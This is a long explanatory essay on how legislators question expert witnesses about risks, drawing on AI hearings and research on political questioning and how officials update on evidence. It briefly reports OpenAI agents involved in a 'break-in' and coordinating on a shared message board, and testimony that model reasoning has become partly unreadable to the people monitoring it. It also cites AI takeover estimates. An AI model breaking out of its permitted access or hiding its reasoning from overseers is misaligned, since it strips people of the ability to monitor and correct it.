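Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after telling or consulting the senior minority member. In the Senate, the Congressional Research Service lists only two bodies whose chairs can issue one without that member's consent: the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Hawley held his hearing in a different subcommittee of the same committee, so he apparently would have needed the consent of Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, or help from the chair of the full committee.

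Enforcing a subpoena takes longer. If a witness refuses to comply, the committee can report him to the full chamber, which can refer the case to a federal prosecutor. Willful refusal is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison, but a conviction doesn't necessarily produce the testimony. The Senate can instead ask a court to order the witness to comply, and in the last Congress it approved such a suit against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company. A witness who appears can still invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, or say that he has no estimate of a risk, which may be true.

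Without Altman, the senators relied on outsiders for their account of OpenAI's agents. Chris Painter of METR told them, among other things, that about 1,200 agents had joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. But OpenAI's staff were better placed to say what the company had known beforehand and how likely it thought another break-in was.

OpenAI said that the invitation came only five days before the hearing, so Altman's absence is not evidence that he had something to hide. But it shows that a company can choose whether its chief executive answers questions in public, unless a committee is willing to use a subpoena. If committees made the oath more threatening but kept attendance voluntary, the executives with the most to lose would have one more reason to stay away.

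## How do lawmakers' questions change what experts say?

After a witness finishes her opening statement, members decide what she talks about. An engineer who estimates a 10% chance of a long water outage within five years might say "Yes, it could happen", "About 10%" or nothing about water at all, depending on what a senator asks.

### Five kinds of question

A yes-or-no question about whether something *could* happen gives a witness the least room to state a probability, because the truthful answer is yes for almost any risk. "Should we be worried?" is slightly better, because a sensible answer depends on both how likely and how bad the harm is, but listeners can't tell which of the two the witness based the answer on. Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman this kind of question in May 2023, at one of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings. After describing AI models that could predict public opinion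 and help campaigns manipulate voters, he asked, "Should we be worried about this for our elections?"

According to the U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said much more than "yes". He called manipulation by AI "a significant area of concern", compared it to doctored photographs, which people had quickly learned to suspect, and said the new problem would be "like that, but on steroids". He could elaborate because the rounds lasted seven minutes and nobody interrupted him. He still didn't say how likely the manipulation was or how many voters it might affect.

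A leading question contains the answer the member expects. Later in the same turn, Hawley described an AI system that would know "exactly what Sam Altman finds attention grabbing", and asked whether people should be concerned. "Yes, we should be concerned about that," Altman replied. He said that OpenAI had no advertising business, but that other companies "certainly will" use AI to predict which ads a person will like. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of the industry, said that highly targeted advertising was "definitely going to come", though the technology was only "partway there". Both men may have meant these strong words, but Hawley had supplied the scenario, so neither needed to say how soon it would arrive or how much harm it would do.

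An open question lets an expert explain her uncertainty or change the subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, asked Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM to respond to a question about jobs. Marcus said that AI would differ from earlier technologies but that this might take 10 years or 100, adding, "I don't think anybody knows." Montgomery spent much of her answer on IBM's training programs, including a platform with 7 million learners.

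Members ask for the likelihood directly only when they request a number. This works best when they also name the event and the period. If a senator asks the engineer "What are the chances?", she has to guess which kind of outage and how many years he means. The expert may also not have a figure. In October 2026, Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked four AI companies to "quantify the risk" of a catastrophe, as Izaguirre reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), but she did not get a number.

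Lawmakers sometimes speak without asking a question. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin told Altman that he wasn't sure he was "happy with the outcome" of leaving online platforms alone. Altman said "Me, either" before Durbin went on to list the harms. A witness can do little in response except ask to speak, as Altman did a few minutes later. Durbin let him voice support for an international body for AI on the condition that he was brief.

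### Why members make speeches

In October 2021, Representative Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, had time to question the head of the federal disaster agency about Hurricane Ida. He used it to list crises at the border, in the economy and in Afghanistan. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) gives this as an example of grandstanding and tests whether such speeches win votes.

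The test relies on grandstanding scores that Park, in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, gave to 1,026,677 statements by members at 12,820 House hearings from 1997 through 2016. Of 387 online workers who volunteered, 169 passed a screening and made 30,000 comparisons among 3,000 paragraphs, each time picking which of two sounded more like grandstanding. Park told them to look for members who praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass or attack a witness. Park then used the results to train computer models that scored the remaining statements from 0 to 100. For 300 paragraphs held back as a check, the models' predictions correlated with the workers' scores at 0.70.

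A member can score high for grandstanding and still ask a substantive question. In one of Park's training examples, a member professed passion for a program and then asked why the witness had proposed cutting it by nearly 40 percent. This was rated as more grandstanding than a neutral question about keeping military medical staff ready. But the witness would have had to explain the 40 percent, so the more political question might well have produced the more checkable answer. The least grandstanding quarter of statements contained many words such as "estimates", "assessment" and "percentages", which a member would need in order to ask about a risk claim.

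Members grandstand more when they have little power to pass bills, but the differences are small. Under divided government, the same member's grandstanding score was about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority. The gap was 1.3 points under unified government, when the minority also opposes the president. Statements by chairs scored about 4.4 points lower than those by ordinary members. Scores for individual statements vary much more, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so an expert can't predict from a member's position whether that member will grandstand next.

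Voters seem to reward grandstanding a little. In Park's 2023 article, a one-point rise in a member's average grandstanding score was associated with a gain of 0.07 percentage points in vote share at the next election. A fairly typical change for one member, about 4.3 points, would correspond to 0.3 percentage points, which matters only in a very close race. Park compared members with themselves over time and adjusted for spending, the challenger's experience and other factors. The score was not related to the member's vote share in the previous election, which is some evidence that easy wins do not cause grandstanding.

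But Park says this is still a correlation, and the results were mixed when she allowed for a separate trend in each member's vote. Members whose scores jumped by more than ten points gained 6.6% on average. That is several times what her main estimate would predict, so most of their gain probably had other causes. The link also varied with the audience, from positive at hearings where many members spoke to negative at the quietest ones.

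Political action committees, which raise money for candidates, behaved differently. They gave no more to members who grandstanded, but gave more to members who were good at advancing bills. On this evidence, a member who uses their questioning time to find out what a 10% estimate assumes can't expect to win many votes by doing so, but the answer might help them write a bill that donors notice.

Lewallen, Park and Theriault found that hearings about problems draw more grandstanding than hearings about solutions. This is unfortunate for experts who warn of risks, because their claims are nearly always about problems. If the engineer describes the danger to water systems at one hearing and a proposed monitoring rule at another, she should expect more political speeches at the first. Researchers may be especially exposed to grandstanding, because committees invite more of them before there is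 a bill to discuss.

### How members treat researchers

Members of Congress also seem to make more speeches when the witness is a researcher. *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, used records of 760,000 witnesses from 1961 to 2022 and transcripts from 1997 to 2018. It identified witnesses from universities and think tanks, and measured how much members grandstanded and how analytically they engaged. Members of both parties grandstanded more when questioning these witnesses, particularly those from think tanks and on issues that divided the parties. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less analytically, especially with university scholars. Members whose constituents had less education also grandstanded more toward researchers.

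Distrust of science is one possible explanation. Another is that members find it convenient to argue against a witness from a think tank with known politics, whatever they think of research in general. The transcripts also end before AI became a regular subject, and AI divides the parties less neatly than climate change does. Hawley, a Republican, invited three researchers who study dangerous AI behavior to his September 2026 hearing, and their warnings supported his case for making developers liable.

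For a researcher with a hedged estimate, lawmakers' failure to examine her analysis is probably a bigger problem than their political speeches. If nobody asks what assumptions she made to get the 10% or how much her colleagues disagree, whatever she cut from her oral statement stays out of the discussion. A question about how she got the figure would help her more than a friendly member's thanks, even if the question came from a hostile member.

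### Party differences in the questions

Rudra and colleagues provide another measure of how political questions are. Their program guessed a member's party from a question's wording 59% of the time, 8 percentage points above the baseline of always naming the more common party. The data come from House and Senate hearings between 2003 and 2022, with 1,774 members and 69,149 witnesses. The researchers removed the speakers' names because the program could otherwise recognize the politicians, which raised its accuracy to 92%.

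The results for individual committees are easy to misread. The table includes the parent committees of three AI hearings discussed so far: Judiciary (May 2023), Senate Commerce (March 2026) and Senate Homeland Security (September 2026).

| Committee | Program's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the more common party | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' Affairs, both chambers | 61.0% | 50.3% | 11 |
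| House Energy and Commerce | 64.5% | 54.8% | 10 |
| Judiciary, both chambers | 62.5% | 55.2% | 7 |
| Senate Homeland Security | 67.1% | 64.0% | 3 |
| House Oversight | 72.5% | 70.2% | 2 |
| Senate Commerce | 61.0% | 60.5% | Under 1 |

The program's accuracy is highest for House Oversight, but almost all of that accuracy comes from Republicans speaking more often in the sample. The gain over simple guessing is much larger for Veterans' Affairs, which few people would consider the more partisan committee. Rudra and colleagues suggest that members of both parties question witnesses with similar aggression at Oversight and differ mainly in whom they attack. So the program detects differences in vocabulary and framing, and may not distinguish between two equally hostile members.

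The program did worse when it had only the witness's answer. It guessed the questioner's party correctly 54.7% of the time, 3 points above the baseline, although Rudra and colleagues put the gain at only 1 point elsewhere in the paper. Either figure suggests that witnesses talk in much the same way to both parties. This is mildly reassuring, since an expert who gave one probability to Republicans and another to Democrats would be hard to believe. But the program didn't measure whether witnesses left out hedges. If members of both parties ask "Could it happen?", a witness can give them the same yes without mentioning that she puts the probability at 10%.

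### Hostile questions and dodged answers

In the study of oversight hearings described earlier, Eldes and colleagues found that hostile questioning doesn't necessarily draw out less information. This finding is the best reason not to use grandstanding as a measure of lost information.

The finding has limits. It compares the president's party with other members, so a particular hostile question could still make an answer worse. It also comes from oversight hearings, where members often ask officials about past decisions and documents. A hostile questioner can get an official to give the date of a meeting by repeating the question, but repeating "Will it happen or not?" to someone who thinks the chance is 10% will only push her toward a less accurate answer.

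Witnesses can also avoid a question, whatever its tone. According to Rudra and colleagues' summary, Ferracane and colleagues (2021) studied 20 congressional hearings to see whether witnesses answered the questions and how the form of a question shaped the response. The 2021 paper's title calls the acts and intents in such conversations "subjective", which is fair, because an expert who says "I don't know" may be answering fully or may have an estimate and be dodging the question. A senator usually can't tell which, and is likely to be more suspicious of a witness from the other side.

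### Altman's biggest nightmare

At the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Blumenthal called this effect his own biggest long-term nightmare, then asked Altman what his was and whether he shared the concern.

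The question was open, leading and double, and Altman answered the easiest part of it. He spoke for about 330 words on employment and did not mention human survival. He said the effect on jobs was "very difficult to predict", but that he was "very optimistic" about the jobs of the future.

In the statement Blumenthal quoted, "probably" described Altman's confidence that this threat was the greatest one. Altman could have believed that whether he put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Blumenthal could have asked for his estimate, but instead suggested a milder meaning that almost anyone running an AI company would be glad to accept. His suggestion doesn't fully explain the answer, because he also asked for Altman's biggest nightmare, and Altman was free to name extinction. But a witness who is asked two questions together can seem cooperative by answering just one at length.

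After giving his own views on jobs, Marcus said, "I don't know if I'm allowed to do this," and added that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. He said Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is" and that it was "germane to find out". Blumenthal then asked Altman whether he wanted to respond.

Altman again began with jobs, then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in "a lot of different ways", and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him and passed the questioning to Hawley. Marcus's intervention had led Altman to give a severe warning again, but Altman never said what the harm would be, how likely it was or when it might come. He would have been more informative if he had said "extinction", and more informative still if he had given a percentage.

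Marcus could point out the unanswered question only because he was on the same panel, and he wasn't sure that the rules let him. Any listener could have noticed the omission without technical knowledge. A chair could make such corrections more common by telling witnesses at the start that they may point out when a colleague hasn't answered a question. The chair would still have to follow up with a direct question, such as "Do you still think AI might end humanity, and how likely is it?" Blumenthal's polite invitation to respond was much easier to satisfy.

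### "Minus 12 months"

Senator Ruben Gallego's question to Marius Hobbhahn on September 30, 2026, mentioned in the opening section, was much narrower. According to Liu, Gallego asked how soon people would lose the ability to interpret what AI systems were communicating. That ability matters because researchers now read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is planning something harmful. The question implied that the loss was still to come, but Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," meaning that it had happened a year earlier.

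The three-word answer works well in a hearing because it is short, surprising and easy to quote. An expert who began with "Well, it depends on what you mean by interpret" might have lost the audience's attention. But the question also made a gradual change sound like an event with a date. Hobbhahn went on to describe something less clear-cut. The year before, researchers studying one OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand, which leaves open how much they could still read. A senator who heard only the three words could easily conclude that nobody had understood any AI system's reasoning for a year.

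The follow-up question was better than the original. Asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such systems, Hobbhahn said that researchers did not yet have a reliable technical solution. He said one could train other models to translate the unreadable language, but that this seemed "like a very brittle solution". Hearing a possible remedy and his doubts about it is more useful to a legislator than hearing the date. The exchange suggests that a striking answer does little damage if the member keeps asking questions, but much more if the member's turn ends with that answer or a reporter stops quoting there.

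Just before that, Gallego had asked a very different sort of question, wondering aloud whether China, which restricts its internet, was "just going to allow AI rogue agents to go crazy". He was making an argument, partly to colleagues such as Senator Joni Ernst, who had said that China would not pause if America did. He had a serious point about a weak assumption in the debate, but the panel had no expert on China's government, who would have been the right person to respond.

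### New York asks for a number

On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills in which all 51 members could take part, for the first time since 2022, according to Stan (2026) in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Menin asked each company's representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario".

Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know the chance of catastrophe and didn't think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," she said, adding that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called the response "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the commitment to safety mattered, not the percentage. Stan reports that the staff of Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the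 risk either.

Menin's question was hard to answer well. "Quantify the risk" in the worst case could mean estimating the probability that the worst case happens or the number of people who would die if it did. She didn't specify a time period or say whether she meant one company's models or everyone's. The people she asked also may not have been the right ones to answer. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists their jobs, and three of the four worked on policy. The fourth, Logan Graham, heads the Anthropic team that tests its most advanced models for dangers.

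Experts can also reasonably refuse to give a figure. Daniel Kokotajlo told the council that the field was "more like psychology than engineering", because developers train AI systems and do not really design them, as Gioino reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026). Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of thousands of pumps, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes, so a figure invented to satisfy the speaker could seem much more reliable than it was.

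Dwyer went further and said that the figure didn't matter. That is true if the only decision is whether to train a model and any risk of 1% or more rules it out, but not if a city has to decide how much to spend on protection, because a 20% risk justifies spending twenty times as much as a 1% risk of the same harm. Her answer also left unclear how OpenAI knows that the models it is training now are acceptable, if 1% is unacceptable and she doesn't know whether the risk is 1% or 20%. She might have had a good reply, such as a separate safety case for each model. A council member could draw it out by asking whether OpenAI believes that the risk from its current models is below 1%, and on what evidence.

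People who say they don't know a probability can often rule some out. Instead of asking for one figure, Menin could have asked: "What is the chance that a model your company trains before 2028 escapes your control for more than a day? If you can't say, what are the lowest and highest figures you would find believable?" An answer of "between 0.1% and 10%" would be very imprecise, but the council would at least learn that the company did not consider the risk negligible. The four companies' answers would also be comparable, because they would all concern the same event and period.

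Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). They could answer without estimating a probability. The council would learn from an honest reply which rule the companies expect to cost them most, but not whether that rule prevents the most harm, because a company might resist a rule that is both expensive and useless.

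The odds the council heard came from the industry's critics. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, said that on the current path it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control to AI systems, and that this "could" end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Coxon's "more likely than not" applied only to the loss of control, so a listener who attached it to extinction would repeat the mistake of the reporters who applied James Hansen's 99% too broadly.

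Even listeners who distinguished the two claims had no figure from the companies to compare them with. If the most worried experts give numbers and everyone else declines, the average of the numbers a council hears will be higher than the average expert's estimate. The companies may have thought it safer to give no figure, but this meant that the only figures given were Coxon's and Turner's.

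## Which claims do lawmakers believe and repeat?

A New York City Council member who heard Jacob Coxon say that humanity would "more likely than not" lose control of AI could believe him, quote him in a speech or vote for a bill because of him. Any one of these can happen without the other two. Transcripts show only what lawmakers repeat. Belief is harder to observe, so most evidence on it comes from experiments. Very little research traces a claim to a vote.

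### How senators restated the industry's claims

Leach, who listed the witnesses at the Senate's six "Oversight of AI" hearings, also studied how senators used their testimony. She marked passages, grouped them by theme, and found three ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared: that it will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that the American companies building it advance American values. She writes that senators often left out the industry's qualifications to its claims about benefits and treated those claims as proven.

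In the clearest example, Sam Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI was working on tools that could "one day" help with problems like climate change and curing cancer, and that its current systems "aren't yet capable" of doing so. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer and technology that "can help stop climate change" among AI's "enormously productive uses". He kept "can help" for the climate but left out "one day" and "yet", which made a hope for future systems sound like a use for existing ones.

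Her other examples are weaker. Senator Dick Durbin kept some of the uncertainty when he spoke of AI's "potential" and said drug companies "could" use it. Leach also pairs an NVIDIA executive's remark that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor. Booker can't have got it from that remark, because he spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, but he may have picked it up from someone else in the industry.

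Leach gives examples rather than counts, so a reader can't tell how often senators dropped the hedges when they restated claims. She also writes as a critic of the industry, which may have influenced the passages she chose. In her conclusion, she drops some of the witnesses' hedges herself. She writes that participants suggested AI "will contribute" to curing cancer, and she quotes Stuart Russell's estimate of $14 quadrillion without the "If we succeed" that preceded it. People probably drop hedges whenever they summarize, whatever their politics.

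All of her examples of lost qualifications concern benefits, and risk claims might change differently. Altman had written about a threat to humanity's existence, and Blumenthal made the risk milder by suggesting that Altman had jobs in mind.

To compare risk and benefit claims, researchers would have to list every one the witnesses made, with its probability, period and conditions, then look for members' restatements in the rest of the hearing, later hearings, speeches and press releases. Two coders who did not know the member's party would record which parts of each claim survived. They would have to include restatements that kept every part, which are easy to overlook because nobody has a reason to quote them. If members dropped a hedge in 60% of restated benefit claims and 40% of restated risk claims, the researchers would need about 97 restatements of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting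 the difference, and more if a few senators supplied most of them.

### Do listeners prefer confident experts?

Listeners tend to find confident people more credible, at least until they learn that a confident person was wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), participants judged witnesses in mock court cases. An error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than if they had been unsure of it. After the error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible.

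This is encouraging for careful experts, but it depends on someone finding the error. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun found that people rated confident advisers poorly when they could see that the advice had been inaccurate. When information about accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying the track record of an adviser who sounded sure, even though it might have shown that the adviser was wrong.

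A hearing usually resembles the version of the experiment without feedback. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast about automated AI research runs to the end of 2028, and by then some of the senators who heard it may have left the committee. An aide could look up a witness's predictions from earlier hearings in perhaps an hour, but the experiment suggests that aides will be least inclined to check the witnesses who most need checking.

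An expert can sound confident without claiming certainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with about 4,800 participants. People preferred advisers who seemed confident, but they did not think less of advice given as a range or a probability. The engineer with the 10% estimate would therefore do better to say "The chance is about 10%" firmly than to apologize for not knowing.

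She may also lose less trust by stating uncertainty in numbers than in vague words. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, for *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). Participants noticed the uncertainty when a text mentioned it, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the text expressed the uncertainty in words. "Our specialists ranged from 2% to 30%" should therefore harm her credibility less than "There is some uncertainty about this." But the experiments concerned facts about subjects such as immigration, and a forecast of a disaster may be harder to trust. The participants were also members of the public with no position to defend.

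### What "likely" means to different people

Another disadvantage of words is that listeners can agree on one without realizing that they disagree about the probability. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant a probability of about 65%. He later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). If senators disagreed that much about a water outage that would cost $10 billion, one could justify spending up to $2 billion to prevent it and another up to $8 billion.

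Even when a report defines its probability words in advance, readers may not interpret them as intended. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a chance of more than 90%. For *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. The figures people gave tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but they were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word in the sentence. A witness can give the range aloud by saying "very likely, by which I mean more than 90%", which adds about two seconds to a statement.

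### Do officials update on what experts tell them?

Politicians could be harder to persuade than other people because they have taken public positions, or easier because their mistakes affect many people and voters may punish them. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) tested this on 690 state and local policymakers, almost evenly split between Democrats and Republicans. Some of them read one sentence reporting that experts from several universities had examined an issue and reached a conclusion. All of them then estimated what share of the relevant experts held that view and said whether they supported the policy.

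The table converts Lee's results into percentage points for the first question and points on a seven-point scale for the second. Positive numbers mean movement toward the experts' finding.

| What the experts had concluded | Change in the estimated share of experts who agree | Change in position on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges do not increase drug use | About 8 points | 0.2 (not significant) |
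| Genetically modified foods are safe to eat | About 6 points | 0.5 |
| Rent control does not make more affordable housing available | About 11 points | 0.5 |

These changes are modest, but one sentence produced them. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues found the results "nearly perfectly replicable". The first question measured what officials thought experts believed, rather than what the officials themselves believed. On needle exchanges, officials raised their estimate of how many experts agreed without clearly becoming more supportive of the programs. A lawmaker can accept that most experts consider a risk serious and still oppose the law those experts recommend.

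Lee's main finding is that officials moved toward the evidence whether or not it suited their party. In the online appendix, however, Lee counted only whether officials sided with the experts. By that measure, the message about rent control raised the share who did so by 21 percentage points among Republicans but only 5 among Democrats, who are more likely to favor rent control. Officials of both parties seem to want to be accurate, but some are quicker to accept evidence that suits them.

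A second experiment also found that officials respond to evidence. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Bergan and colleagues report showing 232 elected local officials either strong evidence for a policy, from several large studies, or weak evidence, such as a news story about one small program. Strong evidence raised support for the policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

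One of the policies was again rent control. Strong evidence in this experiment made officials more favorable to it by more than a full point, while the experts' conclusion in Lee's experiment had made them less favorable. Both messages may have been accurate, because a policy can help current tenants without adding housing. But if different evidence can move officials in either direction on the same policy, a committee chair who picks the witnesses can have a large effect on what lawmakers believe, even if no witness says anything false.

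### Large claims and weak evidence

Officials may judge the quality of evidence less well when they have many other things to consider. In a November 2025 experiment, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (*What policymakers want*, 2026) showed 1,713 local government workers pairs of invented programs to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Each program came with a table of 15 facts about it and its evaluation. The participants then chose which program, if any, to recommend.

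| Difference between two programs | Increase in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect, not zero | 28 |
| Favorable politics, not unfavorable | 8.9 |
| Low cost, not high | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant result, not insignificant | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation, not 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomized experiment, not focus groups | 2.2 (not significant) |

The size of the effect mattered about as much when it came from a focus group as from a randomized experiment. Participants also rated a study with a large effect as more rigorous than an otherwise identical study with no effect, by a third of a standard deviation. If risk claims work the same way, a witness who predicts a catastrophe will seem to have better evidence than one who predicts a nuisance, just because the predicted harm is larger.

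Wording also affected participants' recommendations. In the housing scenario, 6% of low-income families faced eviction, so a fall of 1.5 percentage points was also a fall of 25%. Participants were over 10 points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect when the table gave the percentage change. A witness proposing a rule that would lower the risk to a city's water from 10% to 8% could truthfully say that it cuts the risk by a fifth, which would probably be more persuasive than saying "two percentage points".

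Fewer than 1% of the people invited to Spohn and colleagues' study took part, and of those who did, only 2.5% held elected office and 72% leaned Democratic. The results also seem to conflict with Bergan's. His officials responded strongly to the quality of evidence, while Spohn and colleagues' participants hardly responded to it. The difference may come from how the evidence was presented. Bergan's officials read one message at a time, and a review of many studies is obviously better than an anecdote. Spohn and colleagues varied the method in only one row of a fifteen-row table. A hearing with five witnesses, each making several claims, is more like that table than like a single message.

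### How officials treat a range

A range such as "2% to 30%" should make a listener rely less on the estimate in the middle of it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether it does, using 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly program staff in government agencies, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organizations. Each gave a full set of probabilities for how much a program would raise school enrollment, then saw new results and gave the probabilities again.

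The measure of interest is the weight that people put on the new results. Someone who expected a gain of 2 percentage points, saw results averaging 4 and moved to 3 gave them a weight of 50%. The ideal weight depends on how precise the results are compared with the person's earlier belief:

weight = (variance of the earlier belief) ÷ (variance of the earlier belief + variance of the new result)

If the earlier belief has a standard deviation of 1 point, a result with a 95% confidence interval of ±2 points should get a weight of about 49%, and one with an interval of ±5 points should get about 13%.

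Participants did not adjust enough for the width of the interval. In one test, the difference between the weights they gave to precise and imprecise results was about 12 percentage points too small. The shortfall was statistically significant in only that one of the three main tests, so the evidence for it is not strong. The evidence that they gave more weight to good news than to bad was better. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, these habits would leave someone with an estimate of 4.5 points instead of 4.1. The person would also be too sure of it, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

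Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programs. The two groups did not clearly differ in how they updated their beliefs, so researchers may misread confidence intervals as often as policymakers do.

Participants did pay attention to uncertainty when they had money to allocate. They divided a fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organizers would carry out one person's choice. Wide confidence intervals reduced the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, while estimated effects that were one point higher increased it by 7.1 points. Wide intervals also increased the share for research by 5.7 points. A committee that hears a wide range from an expert might therefore fund a study before it considers a rule, which would be sensible if the danger is years away and the study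 is quick.

Vivalt and Coville also found that people responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Brazilian mayors seem to understand sample sizes too. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that mayors and other municipal officials would pay for evaluation results and valued larger studies more. "I asked twelve specialists" might therefore convey the limits of the engineer's estimate just as well as the range does, and it would take less time to explain.

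### Stories and expert information about AI

Before a claim can persuade legislators, it has to get their attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. Some emails told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group and expert information by 28%.

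The two figures are close enough that the researchers call stories and expert information equally effective. Both are relative increases, so if 10% of offices in the control group had engaged, the engagement rates would be 13.4% for stories and 12.8% for information. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, and an aide may have done some of the clicking. The experiment therefore shows what made offices look at AI policy, but it did not measure what they believed afterwards.

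Schiff and Schiff's own account of the study, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that legislators engaged more in states without AI laws and in legislatures with more staff and resources. The legislatures with the least expertise of their own were therefore harder to reach. The emails went out a year before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was less familiar. An email about AI might have a different effect now that legislators receive so many.

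Stories help only some of the time. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes trials in which legislators clicked on a fact sheet about substance use more often when senders told their own stories, and less often when the story was about somebody else. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* reports that stories sometimes reduced state legislators' support for public spending on childcare. An engineer would probably do better to describe an intrusion she investigated herself than to retell a case from the news.

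### What congressional staff want science for

Members of Congress get much of their science from aides, who often look for it after the office has taken a position. Between November 2017 and February 2019, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues interviewed 58 aides who handled energy, natural resources or science for individual members, and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year as congressional fellows (*Science communication in Congress*, 2023). The researchers distinguished "strategic" use of science, which supports or defends an established position, from "substantive" use, which helps an office decide its position.

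Aides used science strategically 73% of the time and substantively 19% of the time, and fellows 68% and 18%, according to *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics. Fancy Comma's *Comparing Scientists’ and Non-Scientists’ Use of Science in Congress* (2024), a report on a talk by Akerlof, gives rounder figures for the aides, 70% and 30%. In both sources, strategic use was more than twice as common as substantive use. The fellows' scientific training apparently made little difference to how they used science, although they had less trouble finding and understanding research. More than half of the fellows said that other considerations outweighed the science.

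Strategic use can be honest, since an office may have based its position on good evidence years earlier, but it changes which claims are useful. An aide whose senator already supports AI liability needs a warning that backs the bill, and a range from 2% to 30% makes the warning harder to use. An aide whose senator is undecided might want the range but has less chance of understanding it. Lack of time was a problem for 94% of aides in substantive work and 67% in strategic work. Undecided offices also had more trouble finding research and knowing whom to call, perhaps because advocacy groups quickly supply science to an office that has picked a side.

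Hedges might also disappear while aides prepare a member's public statements. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) note in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* that floor speeches, hearings and press releases are among the most frequent uses of science in Congress. Close to 60% of the aides in their study found it difficult to explain science to outsiders. An aide who isn't sure what a condition means will find it easier to omit the condition than to reword it, so some claims may lose their hedges without anyone intending to mislead.

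Energy and the environment divide the parties sharply, which probably makes strategic use more common there than elsewhere. Akerlof and colleagues' results may therefore overstate the problem for newer subjects. Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* suggests that researchers have the best chance of informing decisions on emerging technologies that haven't yet polarized the parties. AI was such a subject in 2023. Once senators have introduced bills and defended them on television, their offices will want different things from an expert.

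### From belief to votes

Officials' survey answers are probably closer to their sincere beliefs than what senators say on camera, but none of these experiments compared an official's private estimate of a risk with what the same person later said in public. A senator who privately accepts the engineer's 10% estimate might still tell voters that AI will shut off their water. Another might think 10% is too low but say nothing because the issue is associated with the other party. Someone who read only the transcripts would think the first senator was badly informed and the second was unconcerned.

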